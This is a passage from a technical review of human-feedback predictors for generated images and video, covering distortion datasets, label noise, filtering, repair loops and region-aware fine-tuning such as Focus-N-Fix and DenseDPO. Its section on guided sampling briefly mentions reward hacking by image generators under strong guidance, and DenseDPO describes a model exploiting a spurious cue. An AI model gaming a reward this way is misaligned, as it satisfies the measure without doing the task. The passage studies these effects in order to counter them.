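To get clips that were likely to go wrong, the researchers collected real videos with complex movement and turned their captions into prompts. For each prompt, two generators, such as Kling and Sora, each produced a clip, and the researchers paired frames from the same moment in both clips. For some pairs, both generators started from a frame of a real video, so that the content was the same and people could compare only the quality. The researchers collected about 15,000 pairs, or 30,000 frames.

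Twenty annotators chose the better frame in each pair and named the types of distortion, while 14 reviewers checked their work in two rounds. Annotators also drew boxes around distorted regions. In a final check of 10% of the annotations, the boxes were more than 95% accurate and the labels more than 90% accurate.

The boxes mainly guided Gemini 2.5 Pro in writing explanations of the labels, as Gemini models did for ImageDoctor and ARGUS. Wang and colleagues kept 6,000 explanations whose labels and regions were accurate. They had no human scores for single frames, so they drew scores at random from a range that depended on the number of distortion types: 4 to 5 for none, 3 to 4 for one, 2 to 3 for two, and 1 to 2 for three or more. These scores ignore severity, so a frame with slight blur and a slightly bent finger scores lower than a frame with one grotesque face.

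Reinforcement learning then brings REACT's scores closer to people's choices. The reward is higher when the scores for two frames make the annotators' preference more probable under the formula with ties. It also adds 0.6 for each correct distortion label and subtracts 0.2 for each wrong or missing one. If a frame has an extra limb and motion blur, and REACT outputs the labels for an extra limb and a deformed face, the label reward is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. Unlike the reward for ARGUS, this reward does not check locations. REACT outputs only a set of labels and a score, so a developer who wants to repair the flawed region still needs another model to find it.

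### Choosing which frames to examine

REACT scores a video by examining frames in two rounds. The first round samples frames sparsely across the clip. If all those frames score well, the second round samples frames from the gaps between them. If some score badly, the second round concentrates on neighboring frames, because a distortion usually lasts several frames. The video's score is the average over both rounds.

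Suppose one of ten evenly spaced frames is badly distorted and scores 1, while the others score 4.5. The average is 4.15, which makes the clip look fine. If the second round finds two more distorted frames nearby, three of the ten frames score 1 and the average falls to 3.45. The method gives a brief flaw more weight, but only if the first round included a frame that shows it.

Wang and colleagues tested REACT on 500 pairs of videos that people had compared for distortions. The table shows the percentage of human judgments that each model predicted correctly, both with and without tied pairs.

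| Model | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | 34.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0 | 53.4 |
| VideoReward | 41.5 | 55.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 41.6 | 70.1 |
| REACT, without the two-round method | 51.9 | 72.5 |
| REACT | 61.0 | 81.3 |

When one clip was clearly less distorted than the other, VideoScore2 and VideoReward did little better than guessing at which one it was. The comparison favors REACT because it learned from the same kind of annotations used in the test, while the other two rate general visual and motion quality. Still, the result suggests that developers who tune a generator on those general scores can't count on them to penalize distortions such as an extra arm.

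In a separate test on 2,100 frames, REACT flagged 87% of the distorted frames but also 41% of the normal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 51% and 29%, respectively. MagicAssessor, a detector that the MagicMirror team trained on images, barely distinguished the two, flagging 41% of the distorted frames and 32% of the normal ones. Wang and colleagues explain that distortions in images tend to be sharp and well defined, while those in video are blurry and fragmented.

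REACT's published precision casts some doubt on this test. The other models' figures imply that about 84% of the test frames are distorted, while REACT's imply 69% when calculated from its results for distorted frames and 57% when calculated from its results for normal frames. If REACT was tested on a different selection of frames, the comparison with the other models is not valid.

### How much region-level data exists for video

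VideoFeedback and the two other video datasets discussed below, Video-Bench and VAPref-10K, contain scores or choices but no marked regions. REACT's dataset has about 30,000 frames, a twentieth of the number of images in Achilles-600K. REACT's boxes each apply to a single frame, so they don't show when a flaw begins and ends, or whether boxes in two frames surround the same hand. The tuning method DenseDPO uses preferences over parts of a clip, which add timing but not location.

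The time needed to mark frames probably explains much of the gap. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. If an expert needs one minute to paint a mask, as in the earlier work on image artifacts, marking every frame of a badly flawed clip would take two hours. Software could carry a mask from one frame to the next, but it would be least reliable where an object melts or vanishes, which is where the marks matter most. The results for MagicAssessor suggest that training on the much larger image collections will not fully make up for the shortage.

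### When raters disagree about a clip

With so little data, the quality of each label matters more. Four annotators rated each of Video-Bench's 8,799 clips, so their disagreement can be measured. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the ratings for two of the benchmark's nine aspects: whether the clip shows the requested action, and how good the motion is. It counted a sample as consistent if at least three of the four ratings matched and the fourth was within one point. Annotators disagreed more about motion, where 42.9% of 1,638 samples were inconsistent, than about action, where 28.8% were.

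Zhai and colleagues trained a scoring model on only the consistent samples. They then replaced the human scores on the inconsistent samples with the model's predictions, and trained the final reward model on both sets. This removes careless ratings but also real differences of opinion. If two people find a dance graceful and two find it stiff, their scores are replaced by a prediction from a model trained only on clips on which people agreed.

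They present the reward model as one that predicts a distribution over aspect scores instead of a single number. Part of its training loss is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. But the target distribution puts all the probability on one calibrated score per aspect. If the target is 3 and the model gives 2 and 4 a probability of one half each, all the probability has to move by one point, so the distance is 1. If the model puts all the probability on 3, the distance is 0. This part of the loss therefore trains the model to put all the probability on one score, even when the four annotators were split between 2 and 4. To preserve this disagreement, the target would have to be the distribution of the four ratings.

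The gains from calibration are small. With ties included, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for action and from 65.7% to 71.7% for motion. These percentages are consistent with a test of 99 pairs, which would mean two more correct answers for action and six more for motion. With ties excluded, the gains are two for action and one for motion. The sampling error for a test of this size is about five percentage points, so the results are encouraging at best.

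Zhai and colleagues also compared training on individual scores with training on pairs as they increased the share of noisy labels. The noise harmed training on pairs much more. One wrong rating shifts an individual score by a point or two, but it can reverse the order of a pair, which teaches the model the opposite of what people meant.

### Tracing bad labels to one aspect

Most clips in VideoFeedback have a single rater, so disagreement between raters cannot be detected this way. Wang, Xie and Nakayama looked for doubtful labels by measuring how strongly each clip affects the model's training. They reasoned that a clip can have a sound label for one aspect and a bad one for another, so a single measure for the whole clip may miss the bad label.

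They calculate a separate self-influence for every aspect. Roughly, this is how far training on a clip changes the model's prediction for the same clip. It is easy to work out for VideoScore's linear layer. Let h be the list of features that the network extracts from the clip, and let the loss be the squared difference between the predicted and the labeled score. The gradient is then 2 · (predicted − labeled) · h, and self-influence is proportional to its squared length:

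self-influence ∝ 4 · (predicted − labeled)² · |h|²

For two clips whose feature vectors h have equal length, an error of 2 points produces 16 times the self-influence of an error of half a point. A high value means that either the label is wrong or the clip is unusually hard, and it is impossible to tell which from the value alone.

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. Pruning removes a clip if it is among the most influential for any aspect. Reweighting keeps every clip but gives less weight to the suspicious scores, so a doubtful score for text alignment does not weaken the same clip's score for motion. These are the average rank correlations over VideoScore's five aspects:

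| Training data | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All clips, equal weight | 0.683 |
| Pruned by one influence value per clip | 0.678 |
| Pruned by the highest loss on each aspect | 0.687 |
| Reweighted by influence on each aspect | 0.694 |
| Pruned by influence on each aspect | 0.696 |

Pruning clips separately for each aspect improved accuracy modestly, while pruning by a single value per clip did slightly worse than no pruning. Using plain loss achieved part of the gain, as expected from the formula. Pruning worked best when it removed only 0.1% to 0.5% of clips per aspect, and too much pruning lowered accuracy below the unpruned baseline.

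Both methods also improved accuracy on GenAI-Bench, from 64.3% to 70.2% with pruning and 69.2% with reweighting. But the baseline is much weaker than the original VideoScore, for which He et al. reported 78.5% on that benchmark, so these gains do not show that the cleaned data produces a better model than the original.

The method may be more useful for finding labels to recheck. Among the 1% of clips with the highest self-influence for text alignment, 84.8% had the lowest possible score. One showed a knight on a horse, as its prompt requested, but had a score of 1, and inspectors who rechecked it gave it a 4. After Wang and colleagues corrected such labels, VideoScore's correlation with text alignment rose from 0.506 to 0.516. The correlations for the other aspects moved by up to 0.003 in either direction, which gives some idea how much the results vary by chance. Overly strict labels are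 also consistent with the earlier trial, in which raters gave matching scores for text alignment only 57% of the time, the lowest rate of any aspect.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Recent generators produce sound together with the picture, which adds new ways to fail. A voice can be clear and synchronized but speak the wrong words, or cheerful music can accompany a funeral. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) collects human judgments of clips with sound in a dataset called VAPref-10K. Annotators choose the better of two clips and then mark the aspects that justify their choice, rather than scoring every aspect. The aspects are match with the prompt, consistency between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, and completeness and coherence.

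This format takes less effort than giving ten separate scores and avoids differences between strict and lenient raters, but it gives less information about how the clips compare on each aspect. If an annotator marks only audio quality, the losing clip may look just as good as the winner, or better. A halo effect is still possible, because someone who likes a clip may find several reasons for it afterwards. Huang and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed on the choices or the reasons.

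The training set has 9,146 difficult pairs. Both clips in each come from the same generator and prompt and differ only in their random starting noise, so a model can't succeed by recognizing the better generator. In a pilot study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels matched people's on 80% of easy pairs but only 60% of difficult ones. The researchers therefore used Gemini to label 4,390 easy pairs and people to label the rest.

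Huang and colleagues trained their predictor, VA-Judger, in three stages. It first learned from Gemini's written comparisons of the easy pairs. Each comparison scores both clips from 1 to 10 on all five aspects. Gemini also wrote comparisons of the difficult pairs, but the researchers kept only the 4,436, fewer than half, that matched the human choice and gave the preferred clip a higher score on every aspect the annotator had marked.

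The last stage is reinforcement learning. Half of the reward depends on whether the final choice is right, and the other half on the share of marked aspects on which the preferred clip scores higher. Suppose an annotator prefers clip 1 for its video and audio quality. VA-Judger also chooses clip 1 and scores its video higher, but gives clip 2 the better score for audio. The reward is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. If VA-Judger had chosen clip 1 but scored clip 2 higher on both aspects, the reward would be only 0.5.

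These are the percentages of human choices that VA-Judger and other models predicted correctly:

| Model | Easy pairs | Difficult pairs, familiar generators | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign (video only) | 62.25 | 53.20 | 48.40 |
| Seven automatic metrics combined | 67.00 | 58.00 | 52.40 |
| Qwen3-Omni, before this training | 63.25 | 54.80 | 55.00 |
| CLAP (match between text and audio) | 51.25 | 52.00 | 66.20 |
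| VA-Judger | 76.25 | 66.00 | 63.40 |

VideoAlign, which comes from the same work as VideoReward, does not process sound and falls to chance level on clips from unseen generators. VA-Judger improves on Qwen3-Omni, the model it started from, by 8 to 13 percentage points in every column. CLAP ignores the picture but scores 2.8 points higher than VA-Judger on unseen generators, though with 500 pairs in that test, the difference may be chance. CLAP does no better than guessing on the other two sets, so it cannot replace a trained predictor. Its result on unseen generators suggests that the sound decided many of the choices between clips from the newest generators.

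## Using the predictions to filter, select and repair images

A developer can use a feedback predictor without inventing a new training algorithm. Liang and colleagues tried three uses of RAHF, and Guo and colleagues tried a fourth with ImageDoctor. The two teams reported measurements only for filtering. They showed example pictures for the other uses, although some measurements are now available from later systems.

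| Use | Prediction it relies on | Extra computing | Original evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training images | Plausibility score | Eight images per prompt, then fine-tuning | Blind comparison by six raters |
| Guiding the sampler | Aesthetic or overall score | A gradient through the predictor at each step | Example pictures |
| Keeping the best of 16 | Four aspect scores | 16 images for each one kept | Example pictures |
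| Redrawing flawed regions | Artifact heatmap and plausibility score | Several redrawn versions of each image | Example pictures |

### Filtering the training images

To test whether RAHF was useful beyond the images it had learned from, Liang and colleagues used it to filter images from Muse, a generator with a different design from the Stable Diffusion models behind RichHF-18K. They wrote five prompts by hand and had the language model PaLM 2 produce 12,564 similar ones. Muse generated eight images for each, about 100,000 in total, and RAHF scored their plausibility. The researchers kept the highest-scoring image for each prompt if its score was above 0.8, which is 4.2 on the annotators' scale of 1 to 5, and fine-tuned Muse on the selected images.

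The test used 100 new prompts from the TIFA benchmark. Six people compared the plausibility of the two models' images without knowing which model had made which. They judged the tuned model better in 51.8% of comparisons, equal in 31.3% and worse in 16.8%. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the six raters always agreed and there were therefore only 100 independent results. But the experiment had no control, such as a copy of Muse tuned on randomly chosen images, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from selecting images with RAHF. The raters also judged only plausibility, so the results don't show whether the images became less beautiful or less faithful to the prompt.

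Filtering images by score ignores the heatmap. An image that scores 0.85 may still have one bad finger, and fine-tuning on it trains Muse to reproduce that finger along with everything else. An image with a ruined hand and a flawless background is discarded, so the background isn't used for training either.

Difficult prompts also tend to drop out, so the training set contains few examples of what the generator does worst. If half of Muse's images for an easy prompt would pass the threshold, that prompt has a 99.6% chance of contributing at least one image, compared with 15% for a hard prompt if only 2% of its images would pass.

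### Guiding the sampler with a score

In guided sampling, the predictor scores an estimate of the finished image at each denoising step, and the gradient of that score is used to adjust the sample. Liang and colleagues did this with a latent diffusion model, using the aesthetic score for a close-up of a paperclip and the overall score for a stained-glass picture of "kitten sushi". RAHF was trained on finished images, so its scores are probably least reliable early in sampling, when the estimate is still blurry.

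Susladkar, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, tested a more elaborate version that combines several rewards, including HPSv2, two rewards tied to regions, and one from a model that answers questions about the image. One region reward checks whether the right part of the image matches a phrase from the prompt. The other uses a segmentation model to outline the requested object and penalizes traces of it elsewhere. A controller changes the weight of each reward during sampling.

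On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects, attributes and positions, guidance raised FLUX's score for color from 0.75 to 0.88 and for complex prompts from 0.47 to 0.57. ReNO, an earlier reward-based method that also needs no training, reached 0.81 and 0.49. Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark, which also uses a question-answering model to grade colors.

Susladkar and colleagues also plotted the gradients in image-editing tests. A single global reward spread the gradients over the whole image, while region rewards concentrated them on the relevant object. These regions come from the prompt, so the method can direct a change to the tulips but doesn't locate defects such as a deformed hand.

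Strong guidance can also lead to reward hacking. For editing, Susladkar and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the result back towards the source image. Of the components they tested, removing this term reduced fidelity to the source the most.

### Keeping the best of many

Selecting among generated images does not require changing the sampler. Guo and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with FLUX.1-dev and used ImageDoctor's four scores to select among them. In their examples, the selected images follow the prompt more closely and show objects at a realistic size.

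If image quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 images is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting with a predictor that has correlation r to human judgment gives r times that gain. For ImageDoctor, whose plausibility correlation is 0.727, a rough estimate of the gain is 1.28 standard deviations. The true gain is probably smaller, because that correlation comes from a test set of mixed prompts, and images for the same prompt are more alike. Each doubling of the number of images doubles the compute but adds less to the expected gain, which rises from 1.03 with 8 images to 1.28 with 16 and 1.50 with 32.

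Selection can only return images that the generator makes. If 5% of the outputs for a prompt are free of defects, a batch of 16 contains at least one such image 56% of the time. Selecting that image discards the other 15, including any with a better composition but one bad hand.

### Redrawing the flawed region

Repair redraws the flawed parts of an image and keeps the rest. Liang and colleagues make a mask from RAHF's artifact heatmap by selecting the locations above a fixed value (thresholding) and expanding the selected area by a margin (dilation). Muse's inpainting mode then redraws the masked region to match the prompt and the surrounding picture. This produces several versions, and the one with the highest RAHF plausibility score is used.

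The mask needs a margin because a tight mask might leave the stump of a sixth finger at its edge, which the inpainting model would tend to continue. The threshold is harder to set. In the earlier example, the network had narrowed a flaw down to five places, and the best prediction under squared error was 0.2 at each. A threshold of 0.5 would produce an empty mask, while a threshold of 0.1 would redraw all five places, four of which have no flaw.

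*Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) turns this procedure into a loop and evaluates it. Its flaw predictor resembles RAHF, but the training loss combines squared error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A vision-language model then names and describes the type of flaw in each masked region, and an editing model redraws the region. The predictor checks the result, and the loop typically ends after two or three rounds. The training data, GenBlemish-27K, has 27,507 marked flaws on 6,025 images, and 46.8% of the flaws are on hands.

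The table shows the average plausibility of the test images after editing, as scored with the RichHF-18K measures. The unedited images score 44.21.

| Editing model | Used alone | Within the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Edit | 44.44 | 47.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.41 | 46.81 |
| FLUX-Fill | 44.12 | 46.18 |
| SD-inpainting | 45.18 | 46.71 |

Capable editors barely improved the images without a diagnosis. The loop probably does better mostly because it locates and describes the flaws, although it also gives the editor more than one attempt.

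The gain looks small, about 0.12 points on the five-point scale if these are the usual scores from 0 to 1 multiplied by 100. But in a blind comparison with the originals, five participants found the retouched image better in 83.2% of cases and worse in 6.6%. Someone comparing two nearly identical pictures will notice a repaired hand, while the repair may hardly change a score for the whole image. The human result is also stronger evidence than the score, because a scorer similar to the flaw predictor may miss the same flaws.

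### When a repair causes damage

The test images in GenBlemish-27K have 4.6 marked flaws on average, so the results show little about how the loop affects images without flaws. Shen and colleagues found that RAHF's heatmaps overemphasize faces and limbs, much as its annotators did, so false alarms are likely in those images.

Redrawing a good hand can introduce errors. To build part of its data, *SalArt-VQA* inpainted fingers, toes and facial features in good images, which gave pairs that differed by one obvious flaw. The prompts didn't ask for errors, but redrawing such fine structures in a tight region produced them within five attempts for every image kept. A repair system therefore needs to compare each new version with the original and be able to keep the original.

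Inpainting can also change pixels outside the mask. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, note that latent-diffusion inpainting sends the whole image through the encoder and decoder, which subtly shifts its fine texture everywhere. They studied this shift because detectors of AI-generated images rely on it. Their remedy is to copy the original pixels back outside the edited region. This would also work for repairs, and it would stop small changes from building up over several rounds.

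*GenShield* (2026) combines diagnosis and repair in one model, which alternates between them until it finds no more artifacts. In one example, it detects a missing lens in a woman's sunglasses, repairs the picture, and stops when it classifies the image as normal. Nothing in this loop catches flaws that the model can't detect, so it can stop while they remain in the image.

### Correcting mismatches with the prompt

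A heatmap helps little when an object is missing from the image. Several systems instead work from the parts of the prompt that the image fails to show, but they identify these parts with general vision-language models rather than predictors trained on marked keywords.

In *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), a multimodal model compares the generated image with the prompt and rewrites the prompt to be more explicit. The generator then draws a new image, and the cycle repeats. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) limits this to one extra image. Its method, TARA, splits the prompt into separate claims, checks each against the image, and chooses a type of correction for each failure, such as a missing object or wrong lettering. It then merges the corrections into one new prompt. In a worked example with a prompt for vines that spell "knowledge is power", the share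 of satisfied claims rises from 0.00 to 0.83.

Rewriting the prompt discards the first image, including the parts that were right. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) warns that a revised prompt may fix one error and introduce others. When collecting examples to train a prompt rewriter, the paper accepts a revision only if the new image fixes the diagnosed error, still meets the original request and has no new visual errors.

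Editing keeps more of the first image. *RAISE* (2026) converts unmet requirements into a list of small edits. It can apply the most important edit and leave the rest for the next round, or combine them all into one instruction.

### Wrong diagnoses and failed edits

When such a system fails, either the diagnosis was wrong or the editor couldn't carry out a correct instruction. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes using GenEval, a benchmark that checks images for the requested objects, counts, colors and positions with an object detector. When an image fails, the detector's output shows why, such as two handbags where the prompt asks for four. The researchers used this to derive the correct instruction, in this case to add two more handbags so that there are exactly four. They call these oracle instructions. They then gave the same editor the same images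 with instructions from different sources.

| Source of instructions | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 42.2 | 72.0 |
| Untrained critic | 50.9 | 74.1 |
| Trained critic | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| Oracle | 64.3 | 81.2 |

The critic is a vision-language model that examines the image and proposes an edit. The untrained version identified the right error and object in only 39% of the failed images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. When an image had too few objects, it proposed removing objects 84 times and adding them 33 times. Training it on oracle instructions for other prompts made it much better. Although it was trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, it also helped with the newer generator, where it repaired 109 images and spoiled 16.

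Even with correct instructions, the editor failed to repair 61% of the faulty images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so better feedback predictors can't solve this problem. A second editor did about as badly on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. In more than half of the failed repairs of those images, an object the editor should have added was still missing.

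Generating a new image from different starting noise takes fewer resources than editing, but it repaired 16% of the failures in a sample, while editing with oracle instructions repaired 37%. For counting errors, generating a new image did just as well as editing, repairing 15 of 58 compared with 13.

The trained critic's advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the critic learned from the same detector that graded it. One annotator, who didn't know which method had produced each image, checked samples of the repairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the trained critic led the untrained one by about 3.4 percentage points of all images according to these checks, compared with 9.0 according to the detector. The samples were small, but the annotator confirmed 58 of 60 repairs on the newer generator. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since the critic and the editor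 have 8 billion parameters each.

All these repairs leave the generator unchanged, so it will make the same mistake again, but the edited images can serve as training data. *RPO* (Agarwal et al., 2025) converts descriptions of mismatches into editing instructions of at most eight words, such as one to change a red dog to yellow. It then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion models on pairs of original and edited images.

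## Fine-tuning only the flawed regions or segments

Repairing images one at a time takes additional work for every image. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights once, but it is much less selective. The weights that shape hands also shape faces, roads and skies, so a generator tuned to draw better hands may produce an entirely different picture. Two families of methods try to prevent this. One passes the gradient of a reward back through the sampling steps and penalizes changes outside the flawed region. The other trains on pairs of outputs and compares them only within short segments or masked regions.

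### Passing a reward back through the sampler

Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the weights θ that give the highest average reward:

maximize over θ: the average of r(sample(θ, c, ε), c)

Here c is a prompt, ε is the starting noise, sample(θ, c, ε) is the image the generator produces from them, and r is the reward model. Every sampling step and the reward model are differentiable, so the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in any weight on the final score. Following the gradient through all the steps takes a lot of computation, so a variant called DRaFT-K follows it through only the last K steps.

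In *Focus-N-Fix*, Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025) computed updates from only the last two of 50 denoising steps. These updates can still change the layout, which settles earlier than the detail, because the same weights run at every step. When the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on RAHF's plausibility score, the new images had an average structural similarity of only 0.55 to the original model's images from the same noise, where 1 means identical.

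Some of these changes raise the score without fixing the flaw. For the prompt "A Coffee Mug", the original model drew a mug with garbled lettering. DRaFT removed the lettering, but the model did not learn to render text correctly.

Like other direct reward training, DRaFT can also over-optimize the late sampling steps. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose fixing the noise in advance to avoid this. Knowing the noise ε lets them recover the clean image from any step, using x = (x(t) − t · ε) / (1 − t), so training can use rewards from early steps too. They report that the method more than tripled human-rated realism and aesthetic quality for FLUX.1-dev, but the reward still applies to the whole image.

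### Holding the rest of the image still

Focus-N-Fix adds a mask to DRaFT. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt c and starting noise ε.
2. Generate a reference image I₀ with the original model.
3. Predict the flawed region of I₀ and turn it into a mask M, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside.
4. Generate an image I with the model being tuned, from the same prompt and noise.
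5. Score I with the reward model and subtract a penalty for any change outside the mask.
6. Update the weights in the direction that raises the result.

The quantity to maximize is

r(I, c) − β · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (I₀ − I)‖

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the factor 1 − M removes the flawed region from the comparison. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For artifacts, the mask is RAHF's heatmap after thresholding and dilation, and no gradient passes through the mask.

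To see how strong the penalty is, suppose the mask covers 5% of a 512 × 512 color image whose values run from 0 to 1, and every value outside it changes by 0.1. The norm of these changes is about 86. Xing and colleagues set β to 0.001 for artifacts, which makes the penalty 0.086. RAHF's plausibility score also runs from 0 to 1, so redrawing the background this much gives a net gain only if it raises plausibility by more than a third of a point on the annotators' five-point scale.

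The reward is still one number for the whole image. The mask only restricts where the model can change the picture to increase the reward. This is a crude form of spatial credit assignment, but it needs no reward for individual regions.

After tuning, the model generates images in the usual way, without the mask or the predictor. During training, the mask determines which changes are worthwhile, and those changes accumulate in the weights. To keep the update small, Xing and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. With their rank of 64, a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix requires 131,072 trainable values, an eighth of the original count.

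The restriction applies only during training, but it largely carries over to new prompts. On the evaluation prompts for artifacts, the structural similarity to the original images was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for DRaFT. The 0.78 partly reflects the choice of β, which Xing and colleagues picked to keep the similarity above 0.75.

### Fewer side effects in human comparisons

Xing and colleagues ran two human studies with 100 prompts each. The reward was for fewer artifacts in one study and for less over-sexualized content in the other. Over-sexualized images are much more sexual than their prompt intends, such as a nude torso for "A statue of a mermaid". For each prompt, 11 crowdworkers judged whether a method's image was better than the original model's, comparable or worse. An image counts as improved or degraded only if the votes favor one side by a margin of three. The table gives percentages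 of prompts.

| | Reward guidance | Guidance with a mask | DRaFT | Focus-N-Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuned against artifacts** | | | | |
| Artifacts improve | 28 | 24 | 54 | 56 |
| Artifacts get worse | 21 | 21 | 23 | 7 |
| Faithfulness gets worse | 22 | 15 | 23 | 7 |
| **Tuned against over-sexualized content** | | | | |
| Safety improves | 48 | 51 | 59 | 69 |
| Safety gets worse | 3 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
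| Artifacts or faithfulness get worse | 42 | 27 | 52 | 26 |

Reward guidance, a form of guided sampling, worsened artifacts almost as often as it reduced them. Multiplying its gradient by the mask reduced the damage to other qualities but did not make the guidance more effective against artifacts.

Focus-N-Fix and DRaFT removed artifacts about equally often, and the gap of two points among 100 prompts could easily be chance. But DRaFT made artifacts worse for 23 prompts and Focus-N-Fix for 7, and the counts for worse faithfulness were also 23 and 7. The average faithfulness rating rose slightly with Focus-N-Fix, mainly because repaired lettering matched the prompt better.

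The choice of prompts probably didn't create this advantage. Xing and colleagues selected prompts for which the original model had produced an obvious flaw. This helps any method that generates a different image, because the new image may lack the flaw by luck. DRaFT therefore had more to gain from the selection than Focus-N-Fix, which stays close to the flawed image. On ordinary prompts, both methods would improve a smaller share of images, since there is less to fix.

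In the safety results, Focus-N-Fix made artifacts or faithfulness worse for 26 prompts. Its average scores were still close to zero (0.042 for artifacts and 0.004 for faithfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1) because improvements on other prompts cancelled this out. Safe Latent Diffusion, a method designed to keep generators from producing unsafe images, improved safety for 63 prompts and made artifacts or faithfulness worse for 41.

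Xing and colleagues also tested whether tuning for safety damages unrelated skills. They generated four images for each of 1,632 PartiPrompts and automatically scored how well each image matched its prompt. Focus-N-Fix's scores fell significantly less than DRaFT's in three categories of prompts: basic descriptions, perspective, and properties with positions. All the human studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model chosen partly because it readily produces unsafe images. For SDXL and an internal Google model, the paper shows only example images.

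### Masks from a classifier that only gives scores

RAHF learned to predict heatmaps from regions that people had marked. No such data existed for over-sexualized content, only classifiers that return one score for a whole image, so Xing and colleagues took the masks from the gradients of these classifiers. The gradient measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A map of these values, called a saliency map, shows which pixels most influence the score.

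Raw saliency maps are speckled because neighboring pixels can have very different gradients. The researchers therefore blurred the maps, kept the main connected regions, and expanded them by a margin. They used the same procedure with a violence classifier and showed examples with less blood and fewer wounds.

This makes region-aware training possible for any quality with a differentiable scorer, without new annotation. But unlike a human heatmap, a saliency map shows what influenced the classifier, which may not be what a person would object to. If a classifier has learned to associate beaches with nudity, the mask may include the sand, and fine-tuning can then change it.

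### Errors that don't fit in a mask

The penalty makes sense only if the flaw can be fixed where it is. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog beside a sofa and the image shows only the sofa. RichHF-18K's annotators marked missing objects in the prompt's text but not on the image, so a heatmap trained on their marks should be empty. With an empty mask, the penalty applies to the whole image, and the model loses reward wherever it adds the dog.

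A wrong layout causes a similar problem. If the prompt specifies a red box to the left of a blue one and the image shows them reversed, the model has to redraw both boxes. If the boxes are to move elsewhere in the picture, the mask must also cover their new positions. Under the annotation rules, annotators again leave the image unmarked. Xing and colleagues accept that the method suits only some mismatches. They show an example of a corrected mismatch but note that the regions for missing objects are hard to predict.

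Aesthetics and style are also properties of the whole image. For these, setting the mask to 1 everywhere removes the penalty and reduces Focus-N-Fix to DRaFT. Xing and colleagues suggest fine-tuning this way first and then repairing local flaws, since the second stage should preserve most of the first stage's gains.

### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Reward backpropagation requires a good differentiable reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids this requirement by training on the preferences themselves. Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO from language models to diffusion models in 2023 as Diffusion-DPO.

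For a language model, DPO uses the probability that the model writes each of two answers. Nobody can compute exactly how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given image, because countless denoising paths lead to it. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to both images and checks how well the model predicts how to remove it. In the version for flow-matching models, let e(x) be the squared error of the predicted velocity for an image x. The loss compares the model being tuned with a frozen copy of the original:

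s(x) = e(x) of the tuned model − e(x) of the original model

loss = −log σ(−β · (s(winner) − s(loser)))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the curve from the Bradley-Terry model, with −β · s in place of the reward. This β is a different constant from the one in Focus-N-Fix and is typically in the hundreds or thousands. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both values of s are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 500 and training lowers the error on the winner by 0.002 while raising it on the loser by 0.001, the expression inside σ becomes 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.20.

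The loss depends only on the difference between the two values. If the error rises by 0.001 on the winner and by 0.004 on the loser, the loss is also 0.20, even though the model has become worse at both images. Training on pairs can therefore move a generator away from good images as well as bad ones.

Diffusion-DPO works well enough for commercial models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, applies it to versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters and reports more attractive images with better spelling. Standard Diffusion-DPO still treats each image or clip as a single unit.

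### Why people choose the clip that barely moves

For videos, the usual way to make a pair is to generate two clips from the same prompt with different starting noise. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag et al., 2025) found that this biases the data toward clips with little motion. Current generators make clean clips when little moves but tend to deform limbs when a lot does, so annotators often choose a nearly static dancer over an energetic one with a distorted arm. A generator trained on these choices learns to avoid motion. On 419 prompts about human actions, plain DPO lowered the generator's dynamic degree, an automatic measure of how much a clip moves, from 83.7 to 72.6.

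The researchers therefore built pairs with matching motion. They take a real video x, add two different noises ε₁ and ε₂ in the same proportion η, and let the generator remove them:

first start = (1 − η) · x + η · ε₁

second start = (1 − η) · x + η · ε₂

With η between 0.65 and 0.8, enough of the real video remains to preserve its layout and movement, while the details differ. For example, both clips might show the same dance, but only one might have a deformed hand. The procedure also takes less compute because the generator skips the noisiest steps. With η = 0.75, it runs only 30 of 40 steps.

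The proportion has to be the same for both clips. When Wu and colleagues used different proportions, the DPO loss fell quickly but the generated videos did not improve. They suspect the model learned to recognize how much real video each clip contained, which usually predicted the winner.

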